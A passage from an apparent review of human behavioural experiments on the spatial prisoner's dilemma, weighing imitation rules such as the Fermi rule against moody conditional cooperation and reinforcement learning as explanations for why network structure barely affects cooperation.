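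Traulsen and colleagues could reproduce the average level of cooperation with players who either copied the best neighbour or chose at random. In the first round, 38 per cent of choices were inconsistent with copying the best neighbour. This share fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, to 15 per cent by round 25. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) states that imitation leaves up to 38 per cent of strategy changes unexplained, but that figure is from the first round.

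Even the choices that fit imitation may have been made for other reasons. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and noted that the highest earner in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to copy the best. About 75 per cent of choices matched the best neighbour's, only slightly more than when the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, though the difference was statistically significant.

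They also simulated the fitted rules on larger grids. Fixed neighbours affected cooperation only when players copied the most successful neighbour and never switched strategy at random. With the fitted Fermi rule and random switching, cooperation was the same whether neighbours stayed fixed or changed.

### Larger groups and unequal degrees

A 4 × 4 grid leaves little room for clusters, so larger experiments are a fairer test. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes one on a 13 × 13 grid. Simulated players who copied their best-scoring neighbor on the same grid, with the same payoffs, ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, but the human players reached neither outcome.

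Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how unequal degrees affect cooperation. According to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*, their 1,229 participants were final-year pupils from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. A group of 625 played a weak prisoner's dilemma on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and the others played on a network with unequal degrees. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation fell from about 60 to about 35 per cent on both networks. Hubs did not raise cooperation, although they do in many simulations where players imitate each other.

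Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this to how people chose. Participants were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and they did not seem to consider what their neighbours earned. A hub's high payoff can spread its strategy only if other players respond to payoffs.

Experiments with other games and networks have found similar results. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random regular graph. The network had no significant effect on average contributions.

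### Responding to one's own last move

Researchers call this behaviour moody conditional cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe it with three parameters, q, p and r. A player who defected in the last round cooperates with probability q, roughly regardless of what its neighbours did. A player who cooperated does so again with probability px + r, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated. They cite five independent experiments in which people behaved like this on average.

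An example with made-up values shows why the network then matters so little. Let q = 0.25, p = 0.4 and r = 0.3. In a well-mixed population, x equals the share of cooperators ρ, which stays constant if

ρ = ρ(0.4ρ + 0.3) + 0.25(1 − ρ).

The solution is ρ = 0.30. If clustering raises the share of cooperators around a cooperator from 30 to 40 per cent, the level of cooperation rises only to 32 per cent. The calculation does not use payoffs. Cooperators and defectors coexist because both keep switching strategies. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a population of moody conditional cooperators, steady cooperators and steady defectors, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

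Copying does not seem to explain this behaviour. In the same study of learning, Cimini and Sánchez let simulated players adjust q, p and r by different rules. Under the Fermi rule, strong selection led to full defection, and weak selection left cooperation near its starting level. Only reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats choices that earn more than a target payoff and avoids those that earn less, gave stable values similar to the experimental ones. With the target set between P and R, cooperation settled at about 30 per cent on every network. It fell to 25 per cent when a fifth of the players always defected.

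The match is encouraging but not decisive, because the researchers chose the payoff that players hoped for. When players hoped for less than P, cooperation could survive on fixed networks but not in a well-mixed population, unlike in the experiments. When players adjusted their hopes during the game, cooperation settled near 20 per cent and again did not depend on the network.

People also behave differently when they can respond to one partner at a time. In an experiment by Grujić, Eke and Cabrales with groups of two to five players, cooperation in pairs first fell and then rose above 80 per cent, but it did not recover in this way in larger groups. On a network where each player makes one choice for all its neighbours, a player who withdraws cooperation from a defector also punishes its cooperating neighbours.

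### The case for imitation

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* found no significant evidence for copying the best or for pairwise comparison in three experiments on grids. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, responded with an experiment designed to detect copying. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 points. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. If people ignored their neighbours' earnings, the two groups should have behaved alike.

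Overall, the two groups behaved almost alike. In both, cooperation started at about 50 per cent and fell to around 30 per cent after ten rounds. But players who could see earnings responded more strongly to payoff differences. When the difference was ten points larger, the odds of switching were 1.9 times as high for players who saw earnings and 1.3 times as high for those who did not. The extra response is hard to explain unless players compared payoffs to some extent, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that it could be an emotional reaction to earning less rather than a decision to copy. They conclude that rules such as the Fermi rule fit the behaviour better than rules that ignore payoffs.

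Players responded to payoff differences similarly strongly in the earlier experiment, and the response again corresponds to a noise K of about 4 if R − P is counted as 1. At equal payoffs, however, they switched only about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the Fermi function. The Fermi function therefore describes how switching increases with the payoff difference better than it describes how often people switch.

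This reply does not restore the effect of the network. Grujić and Lenaerts chose a benefit five times the cost because earlier work suggested that cooperation should do well on a network if this ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. They expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation but observed 30 to 40 per cent. If anything, seeing earnings made players less cooperative, since successful neighbours were mostly defectors.

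Grujić and colleagues offer a different defence of imitation models. They argue that models of fixed networks are a first step towards networks in which people choose their partners, where experiments have found more cooperation, and that imitation models may apply directly to other biological or technological systems. Genes, for instance, spread through reproduction, which needs no decision to copy.

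Recent work tries to replace the single rule with several. *When groups attract* (2026) cites experiments in which people copied the majority, successful individuals or successful groups, and others in which they preferred whichever way of learning had best predicted rewards. Its simulated players copy both a behaviour and a way of imitating, and sometimes try a new combination at random. Foster and colleagues move further away from copying. They prove that in well-mixed populations of unequal players, the Fermi rule and similar rules limit how much players can cooperate, and that players can exceed this limit if they judge a strategy by what it would earn them.
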